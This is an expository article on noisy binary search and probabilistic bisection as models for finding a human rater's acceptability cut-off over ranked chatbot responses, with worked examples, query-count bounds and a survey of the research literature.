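# Noisy binary search and active querying as models of eliciting human judgments

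## Searching for a person's judgment with questions that may be answered wrongly

Noisy binary search is the problem of finding an unknown position in an ordered list by asking yes-or-no questions when some of the answers are wrong. Active querying is the broader practice of choosing each question based on the answers so far. Both come from information theory and computer science, and engineers use them to find edges in images, test software and plan series of biological experiments. They also model the task of learning what a person judges when the person's time costs money and their answers sometimes do not match their own view. Companies that train AI systems on human verdicts face this problem on a large scale.

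Suppose a company has 1,024 chatbot responses, sorted from the mildest (number 1) to the most severe (number 1,024), and wants to know where one reviewer draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The reviewer is the *rater*, the person (or model standing in for a person) who answers questions. Each question, such as "Is response 512 acceptable?", is a *query*. The *target* is the unknown that the queries should find, which here is the rater's cut-off, the number of the first response the rater would reject. Any rater would reject response 1,024, so the cut-off can be any number from 1 to 1,024.

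### Ordinary binary search and one wrong answer

If the rater never errs, ten queries are enough to find the cut-off among 1,024 positions. The company first asks about response 512. If the rater accepts it, the cut-off is above 512; if not, it is at 512 or below. Each answer halves the remaining candidates, so a list of n positions takes log₂ n queries. For a cut-off of 300, the company asks about responses 512, 256, 384, 320, 288, 304, 296, 300, 298 and 299.

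This is *adaptive querying*, because each query depends on the answers before it. The alternative is to fix a *batch* of queries in advance. A batch of ten evenly spaced queries would only narrow the cut-off down to one of eleven stretches of about 93 responses each. Finding the exact cut-off with a batch would take all 1,023 queries.

Designers of rating systems still use ordinary binary search. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a study of yes-or-no ratings on online platforms, the first question asks whether an item's quality exceeds 1/2 and the second uses 1/4 or 3/4, so each answer gives one more binary digit of the quality. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) is closer to the company's problem. Each user has an initially unknown personal threshold, and a binary search over n items locates it in at most log₂ n queries per user. Both designs require answers that follow exactly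 from the threshold.

Suppose a list has eight responses, the cut-off is 3, and the rater makes one mistake. The search first asks about response 4, which the rater would normally reject but accepts by mistake. The search now keeps only responses 5 to 8. It asks about 6 and then 5, the rater correctly rejects both, and the search reports a cut-off of 5. The two correct answers can't correct the mistake because the search never returns to the half that contains the true cut-off. The company gets no warning, since all three answers are consistent with a cut-off of 5. On the full list, if the true cut-off is 300, the same mistake at response 512 leads the search to report 513.

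The *error rate*, p, is the probability that an answer is wrong. Ordinary binary search succeeds only if all ten answers are right, and when p = 0.1 the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On a continuous line, where the halving never ends, Waeber, Frazier and Henderson note in *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding* that the ordinary method "will fail almost surely". The obvious fix is to repeat every query several times and take the majority answer. Asking each query three times raises the chance of success to about 75% but takes 30 queries, and asking five times raises it to about 92% but takes 50.

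### Keeping every candidate in play

A better repair is never to discard a candidate outright. The company starts from a *prior*, a probability for each possible target before any answer comes in. If it has no idea where the cut-off lies, each of the 1,024 positions gets 1/1,024. After each answer it computes the *posterior*, the probabilities given the answers so far, by multiplying each candidate's probability by the chance of that answer if the candidate were the true target, then rescaling so the total is 1. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) sets out the form this update takes when a query splits the probability evenly. The company multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer points to by twice the chance of a right answer, and those on the other side by twice the chance of a wrong answer. With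 p = 0.1 the factors are 1.8 and 0.2. If the rater rejects response 512, the lower half of the list gets 90% of the probability and the upper half keeps 10%.

That remaining 10% is what makes recovery possible. In the eight-response case, after the same three answers, the posterior gives 63% to the false cut-off of 5 but still 28% to positions 1 to 4 together. One more query about response 4, truthfully answered this time, lifts those four positions to 78%. (Probabilistic bisection, the standard algorithm built on this update, always asks at the median of the posterior.)

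### What one answer is worth

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. With 1,024 equally likely cut-offs it is 10 bits, the number of queries that perfect binary search needs. For an event with only two outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, the formula becomes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when it is a coin flip. For p = 0.1 it is 0.469.

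Claude Shannon introduced this measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) and used it to calculate how much information gets through a noisy line. He imagined a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It delivers 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty reduces the information in each digit by H(0.01), or 0.081 bits. In Shannon's extreme case, the noise is so heavy that the output has nothing to do with the input. Half the digits still come out right by chance, but the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin, so the line delivers no information.

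*Capacity* is the most information that one answer can carry. For a yes-or-no answer with error rate p, it is 1 − H(p), or 0.531 bits when p = 0.1. The company's first query reduces the entropy of the posterior by this amount, from 10 bits to 9.469. Dividing 10 bits by the capacity gives a benchmark of about 18.8 questions for the whole search.

| Error rate p | H(p) | Capacity per answer (bits) | Answers that carry 10 bits | Chance that ordinary binary search succeeds |
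|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.919 | 10.9 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 18.8 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 36.0 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 84.2 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 344 | 0.6% |

The benchmark is close to attainable on long lists. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, proved that adaptive search needs about log₂ n divided by the capacity, plus terms that grow more slowly than log₂ n. Those extra terms are not negligible on a list of only 1,024, so 19 queries at p = 0.1 is a lower bound that a search may not reach. It is still well below the 50 queries that fivefold repetition takes. The table also shows that a rater who is right 60% of the time needs almost ten times as many queries as one who is right 80% of the time.

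### Comparing two items

"Is response 512 acceptable?" is a *comparison* between response 512 and the rater's cut-off. Much of the data that trains language models comes from comparisons between two items: which of these two responses is better? The usual description of such answers is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Each item has a hidden score, and the probability that the rater prefers item i to item j is

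1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)),

a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the better item leads by 2.2, the rater picks it with probability 0.90. If it leads by 0.2, the figure is 0.55, little better than chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training, describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

The model gives each pair its own error rate, which approaches zero as the lead grows, so it does not allow for carelessness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. To account for careless answers, they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The error rate then never falls below 5%, however obvious the choice, and a lead of 2.2 gives the leading option a 0.86 chance of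 being chosen instead of 0.90.

### A person as a noisy channel

This arithmetic treats the rater as a noisy channel. In this model, the rater has a settled cut-off, and each query asks for one bit about it ("above" or "not above"), which reaches the company correctly with probability 1 − p and flipped with probability p. Gretta and Price (2023) describe noisy search this way in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, as getting the log₂ n bits of the target through such a channel.

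In the 1950s, psychologists took up the idea of channel capacity and measured it in people. A listener who has to identify tones by pitch transmits at most about 2.5 bits per tone, enough to distinguish about six pitches, however many different tones the experimenter plays. The psychologists measured capacity by experiment, whereas search theory takes the error rate as given and derives the number of queries. Its guarantees are therefore only as good as its five assumptions about the rater.

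1. A fixed target exists. The cut-off was somewhere between 1 and 1,024 before the first query and stays there. Without it the word "error" loses its meaning, since an answer can only be wrong relative to something.
2. Errors are independent, each one a fresh draw whenever the company asks. Three repetitions then bring an error rate of 0.1 down to 0.028. If the rater has instead misunderstood the policy on medical advice, the same wrong answer comes back every time and repetition gains nothing.
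3. Each answer is more often right than wrong. At p = 0.5 the capacity is zero. A rater who was wrong 90% of the time would be as useful as one who was right 90% of the time, provided the company knew it and reversed every answer. If it does not know, each answer pushes the posterior the wrong way.
4. The questioner knows roughly how often answers are wrong, because the factors in the update depend on p. A company that assumes 1% errors when the truth is 20% will put 99% of the probability on one side after the first answer, when only 80% is warranted.
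5. Nobody places errors on purpose. Random noise at p = 0.1 strikes the crucial query one time in ten. An opponent who knows the method and may lie only once will save the lie for the query where it hurts most, which is the subject of the games named after Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam.

Theorists state most of these premises openly. Dereniowski and colleagues assume that the target is fixed before the search begins and that each reply is wrong independently with a fixed probability. They let an adversary choose the target, which is a much weaker power than choosing the errors. Waeber and colleagues describe a constant, known chance of a correct answer as a "stylized setting", and Frazier and colleagues call the constant chance "problematic in applications", because answers usually get less reliable as the query approaches the target. For example, a rater with a cut-off of 300 may well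 waver over response 301 but will seldom hesitate over response 900.

### Finding a point, learning a rule, collecting data

Even if a rater met all five premises, we would still have to decide what the queries are for. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), David MacKay considered three things a learner might want information about and derived a different criterion for choosing data for each. Queries about human judgments can also have three aims that are easy to confuse, though they differ from MacKay's.

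The company may simply want to find the cut-off itself. *Twenty questions with noise: Bayes optimal policies for entropy loss* formalises this aim by placing a prior on the target's location and minimising the expected entropy of the posterior. However, entropy does not depend on the distance between possible locations. A posterior split evenly between 300 and 301 has the same entropy, one bit, as one split evenly between 300 and 900, though only the second uncertainty would matter much to the company.

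Or it may want a rule that labels new items. Suppose it has narrowed the cut-off to one of the 256 numbers from 601 to 856, all equally likely, and 99% of the responses its chatbot will produce are milder than number 601. Finding the exact cut-off would yield another 8 bits but change the verdict on at most 1% of new responses. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proved that the gap between information gained and information useful for prediction can be unlimited. In their example, a learner measures an unknown curve of which only one short stretch matters. If it measures at more and more points, ever farther from one another and from that stretch, its information about the curve grows without limit while its information about the stretch shrinks to zero. They also found that a popular *selection rule*, the rule by which an algorithm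 picks its next query, did worse as the pool of candidate items grew, because a larger pool contained more unusual items for it to pick. Their remedy is to score each query by how much it would reveal about the labels of items the model will be used on.

The third aim is to collect data that trains a good model, possibly one that does not exist yet. Of the ten queries that find a cut-off of 300, seven fall between 288 and 320. They are ideal for locating the cut-off, but a model that has to learn from the text of the responses what makes one unacceptable would be trained almost entirely on borderline cases. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, studied a related problem, that labelled data remains in use after the model that selected it has been replaced. They let one model choose which texts to label and then trained another on the result.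 When the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences and a tenth of the pool was labelled, a recurrent network reached 84.1% accuracy on data it had chosen itself, 82.9% on a random sample and 82.7% on data chosen by an older type of classifier. In picking out names in text, by contrast, data chosen by a different model did at least as well as a random sample in every pairing. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) lists this dependence on the selecting model among the field's neglected problems, calling it the "test of time". The models of 2018 differed from one another far more than today's do, and *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that moving actively chosen data from one transformer language model to another is generally reasonable, though the result depends somewhat on how similar the two models' choices would have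 been.

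## Probabilistic bisection when every answer has the same chance of error

Suppose the company's rater meets all five premises, with a known error rate p that is the same for every query, and the company only wants to find the cut-off. Theorists have very nearly solved this case, and the algorithm is short.

1. Give each of the n positions its prior probability, which is 1/n if the company knows nothing.
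2. Find the median of the posterior, the point with half of the probability on either side, and ask whether the cut-off lies above it. On a list the halfway point usually falls inside a position, so the company picks the query that comes closest to an even split.
3. Multiply the probability of every position that agrees with the answer by 1 − p, and that of every other position by p, then rescale.
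4. Go back to step 2.
5. Stop after a fixed number of queries, or as soon as one position reaches a probability of 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of a wrong result that the company will accept. Report the most probable position.

For example, a careless rater with p = 0.3 judges a list of eight responses. The first query is "above 4?", which means "Is response 4 acceptable?", and the rater says yes. The probability of each position from 5 to 8 rises to 0.175, and that of each position from 1 to 4 falls to 0.075. Positions 1 to 5 now hold 0.475 of the probability, so "above 5?" gives the most even split. The rater says no. The company multiplies the probabilities of positions 1 to 5 by 0.7 and the rest by 0.3, then divides them all by their new total of 0.49.

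| Position | Start | "Above 4?" Yes | "Above 5?" No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (each) | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| 6, 7, 8 (each) | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.107 |

Only position 5 agrees with both answers. A company that trusted the rater completely would stop and report it, but under the posterior the odds are still three to one against it. Although answers reduce uncertainty on average, the second one raises the entropy slightly, from 2.88 to 2.92 bits. A "yes" would have lowered it to 2.61.

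The halfway point now lies inside position 5, and "above 4?" is again the most even split, so the company repeats that question. If the rater keeps giving answers that favour position 5, its probability passes 95% after twelve answers in total.

### The fewest answers any method needs

Before the rater answers, the company's uncertainty about the answer is at most one bit. Somebody who already knew the cut-off would still not know whether the rater was about to slip, and that remaining uncertainty is H(p). One answer therefore carries at most 1 − H(p) bits about the cut-off. A prior spread evenly over n positions has an entropy of log₂ n bits, and a search that ends in certainty has to remove all of it. The average number of queries, m, must satisfy

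m ≥ log₂ n / (1 − H(p)).

The benchmark for the 1,024 responses (about 19 queries at p = 0.1, 84 at 0.3 and 344 at 0.4) is therefore a lower limit for every method. The argument does not depend on the form of the questions, so it also applies to batches, repeated questions and questions such as "Is the cut-off an even number?". A company that accepts some risk of a wrong result can use slightly fewer queries. Gretta and Price proved that the average number of queries is at least (1 − δ)(log₂(n − 2) − 1)/(1 − H(p)), which comes to 16 at p = 0.1 with a 5% risk (δ = 0.05).

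Bisection gets close to this limit. Suppose p = 0.3 and each query splits the probability evenly. A right answer then multiplies the probability of the true cut-off by 1.4, a gain of 0.49 doublings, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.6, a loss of 0.74 doublings. Since 70% of answers are right, the average gain is 0.119 doublings per query, which equals the capacity. Raising the probability from 1/1,024 to nearly 1 takes ten doublings, or about 10/0.119 = 84 queries.

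The split does not have to be exactly even. *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via Adaptive Learning* (Ben Or and Hassidim, 2008) gives a formula for how much information an uneven split loses. By this formula, the third query in the eight-response example, which splits the probability 43 to 57, loses only about 2% of the capacity. The company could safely replace the median response with a neighbour that is easier to read.

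Queries yield less information near the end of a search. Once a single position holds 90% of the probability and the rest lies equally on both sides of it, the most even split a query can make is 95% to 5%. At p = 0.3, such a query yields about a fifth of the capacity. Real searches therefore need more than 84 queries.

### From a coding scheme to a theorem

The method began in communication engineering, with a scheme Horstein published in 1963. As Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal (2017) describe it in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs*, a sender wants to convey a number over a line that flips some of the bits, and can see each bit as it was received. The sender always transmits whether the number lies above the median of the receiver's posterior. In the company's case, the rater is the sender and learns the median from the question.

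Horstein's scheme assumes a continuous line on which any point can be the next query. Burnashev and Zigangirov adapted it to a finite list in 1974. As Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, explain, their algorithm finds the position that contains the median and picks one of its two ends at random. In the simpler of their two versions, the company in the example would next ask "above 4?" with probability 5/7 and "above 5?" with probability 2/7. Averaged over that choice, exactly half of the probability lies on each side of the query. For the version that stops when one position is probable enough, they proved that the average number of queries is at most

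(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / (1 − H(p)).

With 1,024 responses, p = 0.1 and a 5% risk, the three terms in the numerator are 10, 4.3 and 3.2, and the bound is 33 queries.

The proof was in Russian, and computer scientists working on search algorithms overlooked it for decades, although the paper has more than 100 citations. Wang and colleagues later printed an English version. In the meantime, Ben Or and Hassidim (2008), in *The Bayesian Learner is Optimal for Noisy Binary Search*, developed much the same algorithm, probably without knowing of the earlier one, and claimed it was optimal up to an additive term of order log log n. The paper's everyday example is an eye test, which compares a person's sight with letters of fixed sizes.

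A real rater's cut-off is not drawn at random from 1 to 1,024, as the prior assumes, so a guarantee that holds on average over all positions might fail for a particular rater. To avoid this, Ben Or and Hassidim add a mirror image of the list, with the answers reversed, join the two into a circle and start at a random point. The algorithm's target is then uniformly random wherever the cut-off lies.

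### Why the position of a query is not an innocent label

In *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański found two flaws in Ben Or and Hassidim's proof. The more serious one is an easy mistake to make with any data from an adaptive search. The proof sorts all the queries of a finished search by position and treats the answers within one stretch of the list as independent draws with the same chance of error. Each answer is such a draw when the rater gives it, but earlier answers determine where later queries land, so sorting by position also partly sorts by answer.

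An example with two queries shows this. Suppose p = 0.3 and the cut-off lies far to the right of both queries, so "above" is the correct answer and comes up 70% of the time. The second query is to the right of the first if the first answer is "above", and to the left if it is "below". We then look only at the query farther to the right.

- If the first answer was "above" (a 70% chance), the right-hand query is the second one, and the rater answers "above" to it 70% of the time.
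- If the first answer was "below", the right-hand query is the first one, and its answer is "below" by construction.

The right-hand query therefore has the answer "above" only 49% of the time, and the left-hand query 91% of the time. Both figures would be 70% if the queries were listed in the order the company asked them. Dereniowski and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the rightmost query in a search using Ben Or and Hassidim's algorithm always has the answer "below", because "above" would have sent the next query further right. A company would make the same mistake if it used its search logs to estimate how often the rater accepts responses numbered 600 to 700.

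The other flaw is that Ben Or and Hassidim calculate the average number of queries by dividing the total information needed by the average gain per query, which can give the wrong number. Suppose a search needs 10 bits, and each query brings either 20 bits or nothing, with equal chances. The average gain is 10 bits, so the division predicts one query, but the search takes two on average. The correct tool is Wald's identity, under which the average total collected equals the average gain per query times the average number of queries, provided that the gains are independent with the same mean and that the decision to stop uses only past answers. In the example, two queries at an average of 10 bits each give a total of 20 bits, twice what the search needed. A valid proof has to allow for this overshoot.

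The repaired proof follows the weight on all positions except the target and, like Burnashev and Zigangirov's algorithm, randomises between the two queries closest to an even split. For a target drawn uniformly at random, it gives an average of at most

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 3) / (1 − H(p)).

Dereniowski and colleagues point out that the 1974 bound has a term, log₂((1 − p)/p), that grows without limit as p approaches zero, even though the search gets easier. Their bound replaces this term with the constant 3. When p is above 1/9, though, the old term is less than 3, so the 1974 bound is better. At p = 0.3, it gives 131 queries for the company's list, compared with 146 for the newer bound.

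### The price of confidence

Both bounds charge for confidence at the same rate as for location. Each halving of δ adds 1/(1 − H(p)) queries, or 1.9 at p = 0.1. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, proved that the true price is lower. For long lists and a fixed p, the best possible average is

(1 − δ) log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)),

up to a factor that approaches 1 as n grows. They proved it in both directions, with an algorithm that achieves this number and an argument that no algorithm can beat it.

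The second term is the number of queries needed for checking. To be sure of a position, the company must establish that the cut-off is above the response before it and not above the response itself. Each check is a choice between two possibilities, and in Gu and Xu's analysis it takes log₂(1/δ)/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)) queries. It therefore takes fewer queries to search to a loose standard, check the result, and start again if the check fails. At p = 0.1, halving δ then adds 0.8 queries. For a risk of one in a million, the leading terms give 35 queries on the company's list, compared with 62 under either of the older bounds. On a list this short, the neglected terms will add to the 35.

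The factor 1 − δ in front comes from letting the search sometimes give up without asking a question. A search that may fail 5% of the time can do this in nearly 5% of cases, which lowers its average number of questions. Gretta and Price also use this trick, and call their version SillyBayesianScreeningSearch. Nobody who wants to find a cut-off would do this, but any formula for the lowest possible average has to account for it.

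Gu and Xu's main result concerns sorting. If the company wanted a full ranking of its 1,024 responses from paired comparisons, each with an error rate of 0.1, it would need about 2.28 n log₂ n comparisons, or 23,300. Without errors, it would need about 10,200. Placing the responses one at a time by noisy binary search would take at least 27,400, because each placement has to be almost certain. A constant error rate is less plausible here than for a cut-off, since many pairs in a ranking are nearly tied.

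### Repeating each question instead

Ordinary binary search with a majority vote on every question needs more repetitions as the list grows. The search makes log₂ n decisions and all of them must be right, so for a total risk of δ each majority vote may fail with probability at most about δ/log₂ n. The chance that a majority is wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions. The number of repetitions must therefore grow in proportion to log(log₂ n/δ), and the whole search takes on the order of

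log₂ n × log(log₂ n/δ)

queries, where bisection needs only log₂ n plus a multiple of log(1/δ). The additional factor of log log n is the price of never going back. Bisection can undo a wrong turn later, so no single decision has to be safe.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), which covers searches among arbitrary yes-or-no rules, conjectures that methods based on repeated queries can't avoid this factor. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues had already removed it for ordered lists in 1994 with a search that can step backwards, though their method has a larger constant in front of log₂ n.

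The table below shows how much the factor matters in practice, for 1,024 responses and a 5% risk of a wrong result. The bisection columns give proven upper limits, so actual searches may do better. For a fixed number of queries, the limit comes from Burnashev and Zigangirov's result that the risk after m queries is at most (n − 1)(½ + √(p(1 − p)))^m. For searches that stop once confidence is high enough, the limit is the smaller of the 1974 bound and the repaired one.

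| Error rate p | Capacity bound | Bisection, fixed number | Majority vote, fixed number | Bisection, average when stopping early | Repeat until one answer leads, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 20 | 30 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 45 | 70 | 33 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 95 | 150 | 59 | 66 |
| 0.3 | 84 | 233 | 390 | 131 | 174 |
| 0.4 | 344 | 978 | about 1,600 | 513 | 643 |

The last column is for a more efficient form of repetition, Gu and Xu's test for a single comparison, which repeats a question until the posterior for one answer is high enough. This is equivalent to stopping when "yes" leads "no", or the reverse, by a set number of votes. At p = 0.1 a lead of three is enough, and about 73% of questions end after only three answers, where a fixed vote of seven would require four more. On a list of this length, most of what the company could save over plain majority voting comes from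 stopping early, and bisection saves a further 8% to 25%.

The gap widens very slowly as the list gets longer. Going from 1,024 items to a billion raises log₂ n from 10 to 30, but raises the repetitions per question by only about a fifth. Gretta and Price ran simulations of a harder version of the problem, in which error rates vary from query to query. At a billion items, their Bayesian method used 2.3 times fewer samples than repetition. They also estimated that the better of two earlier algorithms that avoid the log log n factor in theory would need fewer samples than plain repetition only on lists of more than 10^(10^11) items. Their argument for caring about constants applies fully to human raters, because faster computers lower the cost of running a slow program but not the cost of asking a person a question.

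### Assuming the wrong error rate

Every update uses the error rate p, which the company will rarely know. In the earlier example with eight responses, "above 4?" got a yes and "above 5?" got a no. From these same two answers, the company would give position 5 a probability of 25% using the correct error rate of 0.3, 56% if it assumed 0.1, and 93% if it assumed 0.01.

If the company assumes an error rate a, each right answer adds 1 + log₂(1 − a) doublings to the weight on the true cut-off, and each wrong one adds 1 + log₂ a, which is negative. Suppose the rater errs 10% of the time and the company assumes 30%. The search is still sound, but the average gain per answer falls from 0.53 to 0.36 doublings, and the leading term for 1,024 responses rises from 19 queries to 28.

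If the mistake is reversed, so that the rater errs 30% of the time and the company assumes 10%, a right answer adds 0.85 doublings, a wrong one subtracts 2.32, and the average is −0.10. As long as the queries split the posterior evenly, the true cut-off then tends to lose probability. With an assumed rate of 10%, this happens whenever the real rate exceeds about 27%. The lost probability goes to other positions, and one of them may well reach the stopping threshold.

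Repeating each question until one answer leads by a set number of votes is just as vulnerable to a wrong value of p. A company that assumes p = 0.1 waits for a lead of three and expects to find the right cut-off 98.6% of the time. If the real error rate is 0.3, it succeeds only 47% of the time, and nothing in the results looks wrong. A company that assumes 0.3 when the real rate is 0.1 waits for a lead of seven. It almost never errs, but it asks about 88 questions instead of the 37 it would need with a lead of three.

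So if the company has to guess, it should guess high. The proofs lean the same way. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* the guarantee requires an assumed error rate at or above the true one, so that the update is not "overly aggressive", and the speed it promises is proportional to

1 − a(1 − p)/(1 − a) − p(1 − a)/a.

For p = 0.1 this is 0.4 at a = 0.25, falls to 0.25 at a = 0.4, and is zero at a = 0.1. The zero comes from the method of proof, since a search that uses the correct rate works well. Burnashev and Zigangirov's version with a fixed number of queries also uses 0.25 when the true rate is 0.1, which Wang and colleagues regard as an artefact of the analysis. The version that stops early uses the true rate. Frazier and colleagues need a similar margin. They repeat each query until its combined answer reaches a chosen reliability, update as if it were somewhat less reliable,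 and prove that the search still converges on the target.

The company could also estimate p during the search. *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments* (2017) describes a Bayesian model that estimates the noise together with the target, and probabilistic bisection can use that noise estimate. A cruder method is to ask some questions twice. If errors are independent, two answers to the same question disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at p = 0.1 and 42% at p = 0.3. Thirty repeated questions would usually be enough to tell raters with those two error rates apart. However, a rater who repeats the same mistakes would look more accurate than they are.

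## Comparisons that become harder close to the answer

Bisection asks most of its questions close to the cut-off, which is where a real rater is least reliable. Suppose the chance that the rater rejects response i is

1 / (1 + e^(−(i − 300)/20)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a comparison between the response and the rater's own standard, with a score that rises by one every 20 places in the list. The cut-off now means the response the rater is equally likely to accept or reject, here number 300. A right answer is the one the rater would give more often.

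| Response | Chance of a right answer | Answers that carry one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 99% | 1.1 |
| 340 | 88% | 2.1 |
| 320 | 73% | 6.2 |
| 308 | 60% | 35 |
| 304 | 55% | 140 |
| 301 | 51% | 2,200 |

Ordinary binary search for a cut-off of 300 uses five of its ten queries on responses 296 to 304, where this rater is right at most 55% of the time. Bisection with an assumed error rate of 0.1 would treat each of these answers as strong evidence. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017), in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, warn that the standard algorithm "might fail completely" when reliability is unknown and depends on where the query falls.

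### Ordered coins and a weaker goal

In 2007, Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg proposed a model that allows for this. It has n coins in a row, each with an unknown probability of landing heads. The searcher knows only that these probabilities never decrease along the row, and can flip any coin any number of times. For the company, coin i is response i, a flip is a query about that response, and heads means the rater rejects it.

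The searcher also chooses a threshold τ, such as 1/2, and a tolerance ε. The task is to find two neighbouring coins whose heads probabilities span an interval that overlaps the band from τ − ε to τ + ε. Gretta and Price point out that this includes the earlier problems as special cases. If every coin has probability 0 or 1, the task is ordinary binary search, and if every coin has probability exactly 1/2 − ε or 1/2 + ε, it is search with a constant error rate.

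The goal is weaker than finding the cut-off itself. For the rater in the table, any response from 292 to 308 is acceptable at ε = 0.1, and any from 296 to 304 at ε = 0.05. For a less decisive rater, whose score takes 100 places to rise by one, the range at ε = 0.1 widens to 260 to 340, because ε limits the error in the probability of rejection rather than the distance along the list. This suits the company, since it would need hundreds of answers to distinguish a response the rater rejects 45% of the time from one the rater rejects half the time.

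The threshold also doesn't have to be one half. A company that wants to remove only what the rater would reject at least nine times out of ten can set τ = 0.9. Gretta and Price's example from outside computing is the LD50, the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Near that dose, whether a single animal survives is almost no evidence of whether the dose is above or below the LD50.

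The model still requires every flip to be an independent draw. That is hard to believe when one person is judging response 304 for the fortieth time, but more plausible when each flip is a new person. Aamand, Boninsegna and colleagues (2025) use the model this way in *Lightweight Protocols for Distributed Private Quantile Estimation*, finding the median of a population by asking each person a single yes-or-no question. If every rater has a personal cut-off, the share of raters who reject response i cannot fall as i increases. The crowd then behaves like a row of ordered coins, even if each rater would always give the same answer about the same response.

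Because their method never asks anybody twice, the pool of remaining people changes slightly during the search. They proved that a version of Gretta and Price's algorithm tolerates this. The search still works even if an opponent shifts the probability of each flip by as much as the tolerance, but the final tolerance can be up to twice as wide. They also compared adaptive querying with batches when each answer includes deliberate random noise to protect privacy. For B possible values, adaptive querying needs a number of people proportional to log B, while any batch needs at least on the order of log² B. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) applies the same kind of search to find a median when each observation shows only whether a value fell below a chosen level.

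### What a narrow tolerance costs

The hardest case is the one in which every coin lies exactly ε from the threshold. With τ = 1/2, each answer then has an error rate of 1/2 − ε, and for small ε its capacity is about 2ε²/ln 2 bits. Dividing log₂ n by this capacity gives

log₂ n × ln 2 / (2ε²)

queries. For the company's 1,024 responses, that is about 350 queries at ε = 0.1 and about 1,400 at ε = 0.05.

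The square arises because chance fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of flips. In m flips of a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from one half by 1/(2√m), which is 5 percentage points for 100 flips and 2.5 points for 400. To notice a difference half as large, the company needs four times as many answers.

Thresholds away from one half take fewer queries to find, because a coin that nearly always lands the same way fluctuates less. For small ε, the number of queries is proportional to τ(1 − τ), so finding the point of 90% rejection takes a little over a third as many queries as finding the point of 50% rejection at the same tolerance.

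These figures leave out the lower-order terms, which matter on a list this short. Majority voting at p = 0.4 took about 1,600 queries for a 5% risk of a wrong result, and the same number is enough at ε = 0.1. The majority is at least as reliable as before for any response outside the band. If the response is inside the band, either verdict works, because the response stays at the edge of the remaining range and is itself an acceptable answer.

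Stopping early avoids much of this effort. At p = 0.4, the company would repeat each question until one answer leads by 13 votes. With the rater in the table, the whole search still takes about 780 answers on average. About 660 of them go to the last five questions, when the company is usually choosing among responses that are all good enough already. The company does not know the rater's curve, but it can see that one question needed 13 answers and another more than 100, and a question that needs many answers is evidence that the search has come close to its target.

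### Gretta and Price's algorithm

Simply repeating each comparison requires an extra factor of log log n queries in this model too. Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms, described in *Learning with Comparison Feedback* (2021), avoid this factor and need only on the order of log n / ε² queries. One changes the weights by less than Bayes' rule would, and the other is a binary search that can step backwards.

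Both older algorithms are worse than repetition at every practical list size. Gretta and Price estimate that the cautious method needs about 31 times as many comparisons as repetition would without its log log factor, and the backtracking method about 2,000 times as many. For a list of 1,024, that factor is only ln 10, or about 2.3. In their simulations with 1,000 coins and ε = 0.1, backtracking needed more than 2.9 million flips, while every other method needed fewer than 6,000. The cautious method did worse than repetition on all four kinds of test problem.

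Gretta and Price's replacement has three stages. For τ = 1/2 it works as follows.

1. Run probabilistic bisection as if every answer had an error rate of 1/2 − ε, and keep a record of every place visited. At ε = 0.1, this means multiplying the probabilities on one side of the query by 1.2 and those on the other by 0.8.
2. After slightly more than log₂ n / C queries, where C is the capacity at that error rate, sort the visited places by position and pick evenly spaced ones as a shortlist.
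3. Search the shortlist with a simpler method, then estimate the heads probability at the remaining candidates directly to choose one that qualifies.

The shortlist is necessary because the final posterior may not single out any answer. With a constant error rate, the probability of the one correct place grows until it exceeds that of all the others combined. If many coins lie well inside the band, the search instead moves among them and none gets far ahead. These coins are all acceptable answers, so the record of the search's visits includes acceptable answers even when the posterior does not single one out.

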